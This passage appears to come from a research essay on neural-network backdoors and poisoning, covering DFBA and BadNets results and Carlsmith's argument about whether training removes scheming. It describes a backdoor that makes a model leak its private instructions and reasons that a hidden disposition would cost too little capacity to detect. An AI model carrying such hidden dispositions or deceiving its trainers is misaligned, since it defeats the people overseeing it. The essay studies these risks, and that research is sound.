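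DFBA, the attack with by far the largest peak response, uses very few channels. The attacker edits a finished network to build the backdoor into one channel per layer, without poisoning any training data. On CIFAR-10, DFBA's peak response was 413, compared with 3.9 for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. But when Tajalli and colleagues used a measure that averages over the channels of the last layer, DFBA scored 10.2 and BadNets 16.2.

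Whether taking over a channel lowers accuracy depends on what the channel did before. DFBA is a more direct test of this than poisoning, because it involves no wrong labels and no further training in which the network could adapt. DFBA lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on Imagenette and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The drop was larger on the datasets with more classes, at 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points on TinyImageNet.

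If the attacker edited networks equivalent to the clean ones, the losses in clean accuracy come from the edited channels, and harder tasks leave fewer channels unused. BadNets, which plants its backdoor during training, lost at most 0.8 points of clean accuracy on TinyImageNet. A network that is still learning the main task may be able to rearrange its features to accommodate a backdoor.

### Would training remove a hidden disposition to save resources?

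Whether a backdoor uses up capacity also matters for a broader argument about AI safety. In a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Besides doing its task, such a model may need to work out whether it is in training, what behaviour training rewards and when to stop cooperating. This reasoning takes up resources that another model could use for the task. If training favours the model that performs best, it should therefore select against scheming. Carlsmith was unsure how strong this pressure would be.

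The argument depends on those resources being scarce. Suppose that accuracy rises by one point whenever the number of weights doubles, and that a hidden disposition takes up 0.1% of the weights. The loss is then

$$-\log_2(1 - 0.001) \approx 0.0014 \text{ points}$$

or about one test image in 70,000. No backdoor experiment could detect it. Training might still respond to it, because gradient descent acts on differences in loss that are too small to show up in a test, but so small an effect could easily be lost among the random variations of training.

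Poisoning experiments provide some evidence about how much capacity a hidden behaviour takes up. Most of them explicitly train a network to give a simple response to a fixed pattern. In Carlsmith's scenario, no training example specifies the hidden disposition, and the model has to reason about its situation to decide what to do, which may take computation every time it runs. Unchanged clean accuracy in a network that recognises a corner patch provides almost no evidence about how much computation that reasoning needs.

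One experiment by Wen and colleagues tests this a little more directly. They trained a model to reveal its private instructions when an input was long enough, then fine-tuned it on the unrelated news task, which did not reward this behaviour. The model scored 91.55% on the news stories, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had the backdoor. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Pressure to free capacity could have weakened it, but so could ordinary changes to the weights. The model still only had to respond to length, so the experiment does not measure how much capacity a model needs to decide when to deceive.

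### An experiment that varies width, poisoning rate and trigger strength

None of these experiments varies network size, poisoning rate and trigger strength together. A suitable test would use one network design at four widths, from so narrow that clean accuracy clearly suffers to so wide that further widening hardly helps. At each width, the researcher would poison 0.3%, 1% and 3% of the data and, for each rate, find the trigger strength that gives an average ASR of 90%. The ASRs should match because a failed backdoor may reduce clean accuracy more than a successful one.

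Matching ASR across poisoning rates requires a stronger trigger at lower rates, so the effects of trigger strength and poisoning rate would be mixed. To separate them, the researcher could add triggers strong enough that ASR levels off near 100%, then vary the strength while keeping both the poisoning rate and ASR almost constant. Flynn and colleagues varied strength at a fixed poisoning rate, but only in one network design.

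Each width would also need clean networks and networks trained with the same number of images removed, as in the deletion test proposed earlier. If backdoors compete with the main task for capacity, the accuracy loss at matched ASR should grow as the network gets narrower. If contradictory labels cause most of the loss, the loss should depend mainly on the poisoning rate and much less on width.

The comparison between two widths is a difference between two accuracy drops, so it involves four averages. With the variation of 0.15 points that Jordan measured, the standard error for $R$ runs of each network is

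$$0.15\sqrt{\frac{4}{R}}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 36 runs of each setting. The main design has 28 settings (four clean, twelve backdoored and twelve with images removed), so it needs 1,008 networks, not counting the search for trigger strengths and the extra strong triggers. Abad and colleagues trained more than ten times as many. Narrow networks may vary more from run to run and need more repetitions. The researcher should average all runs, including those in which the backdoor failed, because dropping them would favour networks that happened to learn the trigger easily.
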